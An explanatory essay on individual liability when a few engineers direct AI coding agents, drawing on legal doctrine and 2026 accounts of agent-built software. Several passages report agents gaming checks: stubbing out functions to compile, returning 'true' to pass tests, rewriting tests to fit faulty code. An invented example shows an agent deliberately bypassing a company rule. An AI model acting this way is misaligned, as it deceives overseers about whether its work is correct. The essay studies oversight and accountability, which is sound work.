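# Individual accountability when a few people direct AI agents that build and deploy software at scale

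## Why is it hard to hold one person responsible for what an organisation does?

Organisations cause much of the serious accidental harm in modern life, for example through oil spills and faulty products. Courts and regulators usually make the organisation pay and seldom hold any one employee or director responsible, largely because so many people had some share in what went wrong. AI agents may change this. These are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, for instance by writing code, running it and changing live systems. With them, one person or a small team can build and release software that once took a large staff, so fewer people may be involved between a decision and its consequences. Does that make it workable to hold those few people individually liable when the software does harm?

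### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, so when the policy does harm it is hard to find any one official who is morally responsible for it.

The same thing happens with products. Suppose a manufacturer sells a software-controlled electric water heater. A programmer writes the code that reads the temperature sensor. Two years later the supplier changes the sensor so that a broken one reports zero degrees, and the code responds by heating the water further. The testers would have found this, but a manager has brought the release date forward, so they skip the tests for broken parts. A clerk receives two complaints about very hot water and files them as installation faults.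 The finance director has already turned down a request for a mechanical cut-out. Then a sensor breaks and the water scalds a child. All of these people contributed to the injury, but none intended it, and most did nothing that looked unusual at the time.

One common response is to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter. Another is to blame everyone in the organisation equally, including both the person who asked for a safeguard and the person who refused it. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, found both responses inadequate and argued that we can hold individuals personally responsible more often than either allows.

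The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which revisits that argument, Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person making all the decisions. Within a company, separate groups write separate modules and often add outside code. The finished program then depends on other programs, and on hardware that may itself be faulty. Nissenbaum also described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software firms use licence terms to disclaim liability for what they own. Machine learning has added more contributors, since many systems now include a pre-trained model that many people built. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* nonetheless treats tracing such harms as a solvable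 technical challenge.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) attributes the accidents to software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and a weak response to accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. One person's negligence might not have killed anyone without the failures of the others.

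### Forms of liability

Legal liability overlaps with moral blame but has its own rules. In a civil case, the injured person sues, and the court can order the defendant to pay compensation, called damages. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the court can impose a fine or a prison sentence. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas someone suing for damages need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

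Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*. The US Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists four such states, from the most to the least blameworthy. People act with purpose, or intent, when they consciously desire a result. They act with knowledge when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards. A driver who speeds through a crowded area may be reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below half. People are negligent when they are unaware of such a risk but should have been aware.

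If the heater company's manager reads that every unit will overheat and ships them anyway, the manager acts knowingly. If the report shows a real chance that some will overheat, shipping them may be reckless. A manager who never opens a report that any careful manager would have read may be negligent.

Negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, is mainly a civil law standard. Criminal law generally requires more. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness unless the statute sets a different standard. The code also makes a pure failure to act an offence only where the law imposes a duty to act. This matters in organisations, where much of what goes wrong is a failure to act.

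Strict liability needs no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. In civil law, many countries apply it to manufacturers of defective products, so the scalded child's family would have to prove a defect and an injury but not fault. Criminal law uses it more sparingly. The *Model Penal Code* confines it to minor violations and to statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. Under the related responsible corporate officer doctrine, courts in the United States can convict managers for failing to prevent a violation that they had the authority to prevent.

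Vicarious liability is liability for another person's act because of one's relationship to that person. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully.

### Causation

Under strict liability, a claimant or prosecutor does not have to prove fault, but must still prove both factual and legal causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

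To decide factual causation, a court usually asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court explained this test with a baseball game. If the visitors' first batter hits a home run and they win 1 to 0, the victory resulted from the home run, although it also depended on good pitching. If they win 5 to 2, the victory did not result from that home run. The case concerned a man who died after taking heroin with several other drugs. The experts said the heroin contributed to his death but could not say that he would have lived without it. The Court held that this was not enough under a statute that set a twenty-year minimum sentence where death "results from" the drug.

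The but-for test counts nearly everyone involved with the water heater as a cause of the injury, since almost any one of them could have prevented it by acting differently. In other cases the test counts nobody as a cause. Suppose five managers vote on whether to release the heater, three votes are enough, and all five vote yes. Each can truthfully say that the heater would have gone on sale without their vote. Courts generally hold a person liable for inflicting a fatal wound even if someone else inflicts another at the same moment, but each of those wounds was enough to kill, and one vote was not enough to release the heater. A leading American textbook on the law of civil wrongs proposed that when several people's conduct taken together is a but-for cause, each person's conduct should be treated as a cause. No judicial opinion had approved that rule by 1984, as the US Supreme Court noted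 in *Burrage*, where it declined to read an equivalent into the drug statute.

Someone whose conduct was a but-for cause of harm may still escape liability if it was not also the legal cause, which American lawyers call the proximate cause. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide from a Hong Kong legal information service, describes legal causation as an evaluative judgment, often guided by common sense and policy. The usual test is foreseeability, meaning whether the harm was the kind that made the conduct risky. H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, part of an online casebook, reproduces a 2014 passage in which the US Supreme Court explained that the requirement excludes links between conduct and result so thin that the result is "mere fortuity".

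Legal causation also depends on intervening acts, which are later events or choices that may break the chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm. According to BARBRI, a company that prepares candidates for American bar exams, ordinary carelessness by other people is foreseeable and usually leaves the chain intact, while unforeseeable crimes and highly unusual events are more likely to break it. English criminal law has a sharper rule for human choices. As the Court of Appeal (2026) restated it, another person's act breaks the chain only if that act is "free, deliberate and informed". A tester who approves the heater because a manager has hidden the sensor problem does not make an informed choice, so the manager cannot use the tester's approval to argue that the chain was broken. The people who act last in a large organisation often know least, which makes their acts less likely to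 break the chain and also makes them hard to blame.

### Why the company usually pays

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and work for it. It owns property, signs contracts and is liable for its own debts. Limited liability means its shareholders can lose the money they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts from their own savings. If the heater company owes more in damages than it can pay, the family may never collect the rest.

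That rule protects owners but does not by itself protect managers. In many legal systems, a manager whose own carelessness injures somebody can be sued personally. Claimants still mostly sue the company, because vicarious liability lets them succeed by showing that some employee was careless at work, and strict product liability does not require them to show carelessness at all. The company also has more money than its staff and probably has insurance. When a claimant does sue a manager, the company often pays.

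Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that there is a case for holding organisations responsible, since they are best able to compensate victims and reform themselves. Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because a penalty on a company still falls on its members regardless of what each of them did, and it gives no particular person a reason to behave differently.

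### Contribution, knowledge and control

Individual liability normally requires that a person contributed causally to the harm, knew enough to foresee it, and had enough control to have acted otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility include these conditions, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also treats them as standard. They correspond roughly to the legal rules on causation, states of mind and voluntary acts, although strict and vicarious liability dispense with some of them. A large organisation weakens an individual's causal contribution, knowledge and control.

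An organisation makes each person's part small and replaceable, which weakens the claim that any one of them contributed to the outcome. Employees can say that if they had not done it, someone else would have, and in a big firm this is often true. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person it works for everybody, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson would therefore count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in the absence of any other sufficient act. Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to identify who caused it. A few identifiable people may have caused the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling a well, even if nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm".

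It is hard to hold one person responsible partly because an organisation spreads knowledge among many people. In the heater company, the programmer knows how the code treats a zero, the supplier knows that broken sensors now report zero, and the clerk knows about the complaints, but nobody knows all three facts. Thompson argues that this does not excuse everyone, because deliberate or negligent ignorance is no defence. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. Frequent warnings can also lead people to overlook a real danger. One Therac-25 operator testified to having become used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety, and so missed the overdose.

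Control is split between levels of the hierarchy. Junior staff work within budgets and deadlines that others set, and senior staff set those limits without seeing the work itself. Both can say that they had no choice. Thompson takes this to mean that they did not choose their range of options, which leaves them answerable for what they did within it. The testers could not move the release date, but they could have reported that they had skipped the tests.

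Thompson concludes that investigators could pursue individuals much further than they usually do, but that this approach has limits, because the harm from a large disaster can exceed what all the individuals' faults together seem to account for.

### What fewer people might change

Individual liability for small teams rests on the hypothesis that much of this difficulty comes from the number of people involved. If one engineer directing AI agents replaced the heater company's software, testing and complaints staff, a court would have far fewer contributions to untangle. The engineer would be a directing person, meaning a human who sets an agent's task, grants its permissions or decides that its work may be released. The court could look at the engineer's instructions, what the engineer read before the release, and whether the engineer asked for the tests on broken parts. The engineer could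 not easily blame a colleague's deadline or claim that somebody else would have approved the release.

On this view the three tests become easier to apply together, because the same person made the decision, received the warnings and had the power to stop. The hypothesis requires only that fewer humans made the choices that mattered and that a court can find out what those choices were. It does not depend on treating the agents as responsible for anything.

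The opposite expectation also dates back to at least 1996, when Nissenbaum raised the concern that computers would erode accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* describes how this could happen when software takes over the work of groups of people, because accountability may disappear along with the people who used to bear it. The related worry about AI is a responsibility gap, in which no human seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be blamed for a harm.

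## How much can a few people build with AI agents, and which decisions stay with them?

Individual liability for small teams is worth discussing only if small teams can build and release large software. In 2026, several companies published accounts of engineers doing so, and some accounts are detailed enough to show which decisions the engineers made themselves.

### Two rewrites

Bun is a free program for running, testing and packaging software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Until May 2026, most of Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a steady run of crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI, translated the code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many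 of those mistakes before the program can run. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The old code came to 535,496 lines. Sumner began the translation on 3 May and merged it into the project's main code on 14 May. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

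Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two more looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong. Agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then the failing tests.

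Sumner mostly watched the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong, leaving them to fix the code. At one stage Claude was told to get everything compiling and took this as permission to replace troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner gave the reviewing agents a stricter rule, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but the change added just over a million lines, and reading them all in eleven days would have meant reading more than sixty a minute without sleep. Sumner relied on the reviewing agents and Bun's existing test suite for the rest. The suite makes over a million checks and could run unmodified on the Rust version. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the change.

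The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers but broke for some users.

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's code, took a more gradual route when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. The engineer Stephen Toub, who drove most of the work, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026)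 gives Toub's own figures of about $120,000 in AI usage and roughly three weeks of his time, for a job that would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

The team replaced the old program one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, reports that the work consisted of 128 pull requests, proposed changes that enter the main code when someone merges them. Existing tests ran against the new code throughout. For one component, Toub's agent session started 15 other sessions, each working on a separate copy of the code.

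### New products

Engineer's Codex notes that rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. It adds that agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behaviour, and that new products are harder because there is often no way to check whether the result is right.

Small teams have still built new products this way. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a Microsoft product that carries out office tasks over many steps. A small team started with no code in January 2026 and released the product worldwide about four and a half months later. On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the part that runs on Microsoft's servers. That is about 135 per engineer, or under four minutes per request in an eight-hour day. Agents wrote most of the code.

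OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a slower version of the same practice. Three engineers started without any human-written code and directed OpenAI's coding agent for five months, producing about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. Microsoft's engineers merged nearly forty times as many per person, but that figure is for one exceptional day.

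### Software that no human reads

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can log in to what, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's rules, which forbid people to write or review code. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer and a member of the team, also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room for improvement.

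The team found that ordinary tests could not replace reading the code. Agents that could see a test sometimes wrote code that just returned "true", which passed the test but did nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite the test to match faulty code. So the team wrote "scenarios", which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. An AI model then estimates what fraction of the attempts would have satisfied the user.

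StrongDM's AI team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Google Docs, the login service Okta and other outside products. This let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real products. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports seeing working demonstrations in October 2025, three months after the team formed. He compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing department, and was struck that the team had chosen security software, where unread code seems especially risky.

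Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticizes using the same kind of technology to write code and judge it. Testing works partly because the tester makes different mistakes from the author, and two AI models may make the same ones. Hiding the test scenarios from the coding agent stops it from writing code to fit them, but does not help if the judging model overlooks the same error.

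The essay's claim that nobody looked at the work is true of the code, but it omits much of what the engineers did. StrongDM says people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. Someone also has to decide what satisfaction score is high enough. A court could examine those choices even though it could not ask anyone why a particular line of code is there.

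### The other people involved

GitHub advertised its rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense. The engineer, Toub, had teammates who reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new software. The rest of the team also kept adding features to the existing program during the rewrite. Downie quotes Toub as saying it was done "primarily by a single developer".

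Bun's port came closer to being one person's work, but Sumner depended on what other people had made. The test suite took years to build. About a fifth of Bun's code was in another language, C++, before the port, and Bun includes several outside libraries, among them the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, Google's encryption software and the SQLite database. When such a component fails, people Sumner has never met may be at fault. Helen Nissenbaum observed in 1996 that finished programs depend on other people's programs, and this applies to one person as much as to a large company.

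Small teams that build with agents also depend heavily on the model's supplier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls later made the model Sumner used unavailable for a time. Sumner worked for the supplier, but most people who direct agents have no such connection and no say in when the supplier changes or withdraws a model.

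One person could make widely used software before agents existed. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone, in a year, without AI. With agents, one person can translate more than half a million lines of a mature product in under two weeks, and the result can reach many people soon afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June 2026, and Willison concluded from inspecting an installed copy that the new code was already running on millions of devices.

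### How typical these cases are

Nearly all the detailed accounts come from companies that sell AI. Sumner works for Anthropic, Toub works for Microsoft, and OpenAI was describing its own agent. The engineers had expert knowledge and generous budgets, and Sumner had a model that the public could not yet use. Companies also have more reason to publish a success than an abandoned attempt. These cases show what a skilled team can do, but they don't establish how often such projects succeed or how many firms work this way.

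Some evidence suggests that the practice has spread beyond AI companies. Engineer's Codex lists agent-assisted rewrites or migrations at X, Airbnb and Asana, and reports that a core team of six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks. That is a small team, but the example doesn't show that one engineer can replace a department. In early 2026, Willison's informed impression, not based on a count, was that significant numbers of experienced developers were giving up writing code by hand.

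Cost may keep others from working this way. StrongDM's benchmark is about $20,000 a month for each engineer, and Willison found the method far less interesting at that price because a company would need very profitable products to support it. Bun's bill was large for eleven days' work but much less than three engineers' salaries for a year.

*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* objects more sharply, in response to a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The post calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise a multi-million-line system in months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Sumner has beaten the advertised rate, so the objection no longer holds as a general claim about what is possible. It still applies to organisations whose old systems lack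 anything like Bun's tests. One engineer could translate such a system just as fast, but would have much less evidence that the translation worked.

### Who decides at each step

The steps from a first instruction to running software are often called a pipeline. At each step, a person may consider the question and choose, or leave it to a default that a supplier, administrator or colleague set earlier. The difference matters for liability because a court can ask the person directing the agents to explain a choice, but that person may never have noticed a default.

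People normally set the goal explicitly, and agents fill in whatever it leaves out. In January 2026, GitHub added a planning mode to the command-line version of Copilot, in which the agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan before it writes any code (GitHub, 2026). The user has to switch this mode on. Without it, the agent may act on its own interpretation of a vague instruction, as Claude did when it put in empty functions to get Bun to compile.

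People can also choose the model explicitly, as Sumner did. Copilot's command-line tool lets users choose from a list, although an organisation's policy settings may have disabled some models (GitHub, 2026). Someone who never opens the list uses whichever model is already selected.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent read files, change code or reach a live system. A person must grant them at some point, but one grant may then cover thousands of actions. Developers who ran Copilot inside GitHub's automated workflows used to have to create and store an access key. GitHub now lets them use a key that the system supplies. This removes a secret that somebody could steal, but also a moment when the developer had to think about access. Similarly, Copilot normally asks before it runs a command, but in autopilot mode it does not, so the developer decides once instead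 of before each command.

Telling an agent not to do something is also weaker than making it impossible. Two minutes into the main Bun run, agents began undoing one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes, and Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the instructions. Later, tests overloaded the machine, and Sumner used the operating system to cap their memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

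Agents now write many of the tests, so the important human decision is what counts as success. Bun's tests existed before the port, and Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. People at StrongDM curate the scenarios. If nobody makes this decision, the agent that wrote the code may also set the standard for judging it.

Teams differ most in how they handle approval. At a public event about its coding agent, OpenAI described people as fully accountable for every line that ships, while StrongDM forbids its engineers to review code at all. Microsoft's Cowork team falls in between, with automated checks and reviewing agents examining every change while engineers concentrate on risky changes, effects on the live product and cases where the reviewers disagree. The engineers' main decision about a routine change may therefore come earlier, when they decide what counts as risky.

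Suppliers' default settings also affect whether changes get reviewed. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* mentions that turning on its code-quality feature no longer sets up automatic AI reviews of each change. A team that wants those reviews now has to request them, and one that assumes the old behaviour may not get them.

Some teams decide whether to release a change separately from whether to merge it. Sumner was confident enough to merge the new Bun on 14 May but not to release it, and offered it first as a preview. GitHub made the fastest form of its new software optional. Many other teams set up their systems to release a change automatically once it is merged, so whoever approves it also releases it, perhaps without thinking of approval as a release decision.

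Once software is live, people usually decide what to monitor and automate the monitoring itself. Bun's team runs a program that feeds malformed input to Bun around the clock. When something breaks, the program sends the fault to Claude, which proposes a fix that a person then reviews. If the team did not think to look for a problem, nobody will notice it until a user complains.

When to stop an agent is the easiest decision to overlook, because an agent generally continues until it finishes its task or reaches a limit. StrongDM's agents repeat their work until the results settle. Microsoft's Cowork team includes limits on automated loops among its six main practices. Sumner was watching and so could step in within minutes. An agent running overnight stops early only if somebody set a limit or an alarm beforehand.

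## Does directing agents shorten the chain between a decision and a harm?

Directing agents may make an engineer easier to hold responsible, depending on what the engineer did, knew and could have changed. A clear way to test this is to follow the same hypothetical fault through two teams.

### One fault, two teams

An online shop wants fewer customers to give up while paying, so its new release resends a payment if the bank has not answered within ten seconds. Resending is safe if both attempts carry the same reference number, because the bank then recognises the repeat. But the new code creates a new number for each attempt, so the bank treats the second one as another purchase. Over a weekend the shop charges 3,000 customers twice, and some of them cannot pay their rent.

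In one version of the story, twelve people build and release this change. In the other, one engineer does it with forty agents.

| Step | Team of twelve | One engineer with forty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and deadline | A product manager asks for fewer abandoned payments and the head of engineering sets a Friday deadline. Neither knows how the software repeats a payment. | The engineer sets both and could change both. |
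| Design | An architect proposes the second attempt and assumes that the reference number will stay the same. | An agent drafts a one-page plan that leaves out reference numbers. The engineer approves it and could have asked about them. |
| Code that repeats the payment | A developer writes it and could have checked where the number comes from. | An agent writes it. The engineer could read it but does not. |
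| Code that makes the number | A second developer writes it without knowing that repeat payments will use it. | Another agent writes it. The engineer does not know how it works. |
| Review | A senior developer approves the two pieces on different days and sees nothing wrong with either. | Other agents approve both pieces. The engineer knows that no person has read them. |
| Tests | A test engineer builds an imitation bank that never answers late, and a tester checks the code against it. | Agents do both jobs. The engineer sees that every test passes and could have asked for a late answer. |
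| Access to live payments | An administrator grants it on a standard form without seeing the code. | The engineer grants it and could have capped it. |
| Release | A release manager approves it and an operations engineer sends it to every customer at once. | The engineer does both and could have started with a few customers. |
| Monitoring | The engineer on call has alarms for failed payments but none for duplicates. | An agent sets up the same alarms. The engineer accepts them. |

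All twelve people contribute to the harm, and the but-for test would count most of them as causes. Each controls only one step, and nobody knows enough to see the danger. The architect knows that the software will send some payments twice, and the second developer knows that the number changes every time, but neither knows both facts.

The engineer who directs agents has a part in all nine steps and could insist on something different at any of them. Contribution and control are therefore concentrated in one person, as the hypothesis about small teams predicts, but knowledge is not, because the engineer never learns what the two developers knew between them. An investigator could have assembled the explanation from the two developers' memories, but with agents doing their work, no human knows either part of it.

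The chain of events is no shorter either, though it involves fewer people. The same nine steps lead to the double charges, and the forty agents may take thousands of actions along the way.

### Why fewer people could make responsibility clearer

Having fewer people involved still matters, because the engineer loses excuses that depend on colleagues, such as relying on a senior developer's approval. The English rule on intervening choices would not help either, because it covers only what other people do, not what agents do. The engineer would have to argue instead that the agents' behaviour was too unusual to foresee.

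Access is also easier to trace. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports that agents in companies usually run with the permissions of whoever created them. The paper draws on interviews with ten practitioners and a survey of 370 executives, conducted for Credo AI, a company that sells tools for governing AI. In the payment example, every action on a live account can therefore be traced to one grant of access by one engineer. This tracing fails when people share agents. A practitioner in healthcare pointed out that someone with no right to see patient records could obtain them through an agent whose creator had that right. A log that identifies only the creator's account would then point to the wrong person.

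Working with agents also leaves more in writing. The team of twelve settles many questions in meetings, whereas the engineer has to type instructions, which the software can store. Programmers' tools already record the time and account name of each commit (a saved set of changes), and they can also record approvals and releases. A court could learn that the engineer approved the plan at 11:05, never mentioned late answers from the bank, and released the change at 16:10 on Friday, which is good evidence of who authorised the release and which precautions the engineer never requested.

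Such records prove less about what the engineer understood. An approval proves that someone using the engineer's account clicked a button, but that person may not have read anything first. An agent may also commit code under the engineer's name, so the name on a commit doesn't prove who wrote the code.

In a survey of 239 software practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that 29.3% would pause a review of an AI-written change because its ownership was unclear, against 14.6% for a human-written one. The paper calls this an evidence-ownership problem, meaning that reviewers need to know who can back up the claims that come with a change. The engineer in the example owns the code in name but could not explain to a reviewer how it generates reference numbers.

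The finished code also doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue. The company's rules require all database requests to go through one module, but the agent writes a direct request because it is faster. The code passes its tests, and a reviewer comparing the old and new versions sees an ordinary-looking change. Only a record of the agent's intermediate steps would show that it bypassed the rule on purpose.

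Elsayed and Jones distinguish logs, which hold inputs and outputs, from traces, which also hold the steps in between. A trace is strong evidence of which commands an agent ran but weaker evidence of why it ran them, because the reasons in it are text the model generated. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites research that found mismatches between agents' reasoning and their actions.

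Only 41 of the 203 developers who answered a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, said they log or audit what their agents do. The engineer may therefore be the only person who could have authorised a release and still leave very little evidence of how it came about.

### Choices that no person made

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the main objection in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that this fails for machines that learn, since neither the maker nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what they will do. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible under our traditional ideas of responsibility.

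The fresh reference number looks like such a case, because nobody asked for it and the engineer could not have predicted that particular choice. Whether there is a gap in responsibility depends on how much the engineer needed to foresee. There is a gap if responsibility requires foreseeing this exact fault, but not if it is enough to foresee that payment code nobody has read might charge people wrongly, which any competent engineer knows. Under both the legal test of foreseeability and Thompson's view of executives' mistakes, the kind of harm matters, not the exact fault. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest when the kind of harm is itself a surprise.

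*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Helen Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper and others, argues that two of the barriers to accountability Nissenbaum described in 1996, treating errors as inevitable and blaming the computer, persist in machine learning. Both can make it seem that no one is responsible when someone in fact made a choice. If errors are unavoidable, the shop's engineer released the change to every customer knowing that some errors would get through.

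The objection is harder to answer when it concerns other companies. The team of twelve already relied on the bank and a hosting company. The engineer also relies on whoever trained the model and whoever supplies the software that turns it into an agent. Suppose the supplier updates the model on Thursday night, and the new version handles reference numbers differently. The engineer's unchanged instructions now produce faulty code. The engineer had no part in that change and may not know about it, although better tests on Friday could still have caught the fault.

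Agents can also bring in companies the engineer has never heard of. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, considers systems where one agent splits a task among agents from other firms. The shop's agent might pick a fraud-checking agent at the moment of payment, and that agent might call a third company's identity checker. If the three interact badly and cause harm, no human will have chosen that combination.

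Srinivasan argues that this strains several legal rules. The rules on faulty components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised what the agent did. A claimant could instead sue all three companies together, but would have to show how each contributed, and often nobody has recorded what passed between the agents.

The first two difficulties seem less serious for the engineer than for the companies, because the engineer decided to let an agent hire strangers. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem, because a court trying to divide the blame fairly might be unable to tell whether the shop's agent sent bad data or the fraud checker misread good data.

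Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, tries to derive who is responsible from Promise Theory, which describes systems of independent parts in which no part can make a promise on another's behalf. It follows that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The agent's software does not have to act on the model's reply, so the software is responsible when it does, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

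This gives a clear answer for the shop, but it rests on the theory's assumptions, which courts don't have to accept. It also goes further than most people would want, because Burgess gives the end user the final responsibility for using the service at all. Taken literally, that would blame the customers for shopping there. Burgess also accepts that there may be no traceable connection between a decision and any particular human, and expects investigators to find several parties partly responsible more often than a single culprit.

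### How much one person can check

The engineer could have closed much of the gap in knowledge by reading the code, but one person cannot read a large system in the time available. At an illustrative rate of 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 forty-hour weeks, to read 535,000 lines, the size of Bun before Sumner's agents rewrote it. Twelve people could split the reading and finish in under three weeks, so a company that replaces them with agents also loses most of the people who could read the code.

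Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents, and more than half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to fairly popular open-source projects, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Many changes written by people get no review either, so that figure is misleading on its own. In projects with changes from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' changes and 35% of the human ones had no review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones.

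People reviewed agents' changes differently from human ones. About a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, such as to fix a fault, compared with under 2% on human changes. Among reviewed changes, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human ones had only human reviewers. Open-source volunteers may behave differently from a company's staff, and someone can read a change without leaving a comment. Still, someone who counted only reviews would conclude that human oversight had hardly changed.

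When people do review AI-written code, they seem to be more demanding. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on it than on human-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had some doubt about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

Being more demanding may not be enough. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complicated. Whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI made no statistically supported difference. Participants had a small task with one revision to judge, and reviewers who face thousands of lines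 from agents are unlikely to do better.

Omissions are especially easy to miss. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that people who rely on automated advice are less likely to notice a problem the automation failed to address, such as a missing test. The shop's fault is of this kind, since every test passed and nothing on the engineer's screen showed that the imitation bank never answered late. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them also at Microsoft, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that hard-to-review code was correct.

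Reading code also doesn't control what an agent does while writing it. Agents run commands, open files and contact outside services, and these actions may leave no mark on the finished program. Of the 105 developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as connecting to the internet or running a destructive command, without a close look. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance.

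Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and cannot show what caused the difference, but it gives little reason to expect that an engineer who knows the risks will check every request.

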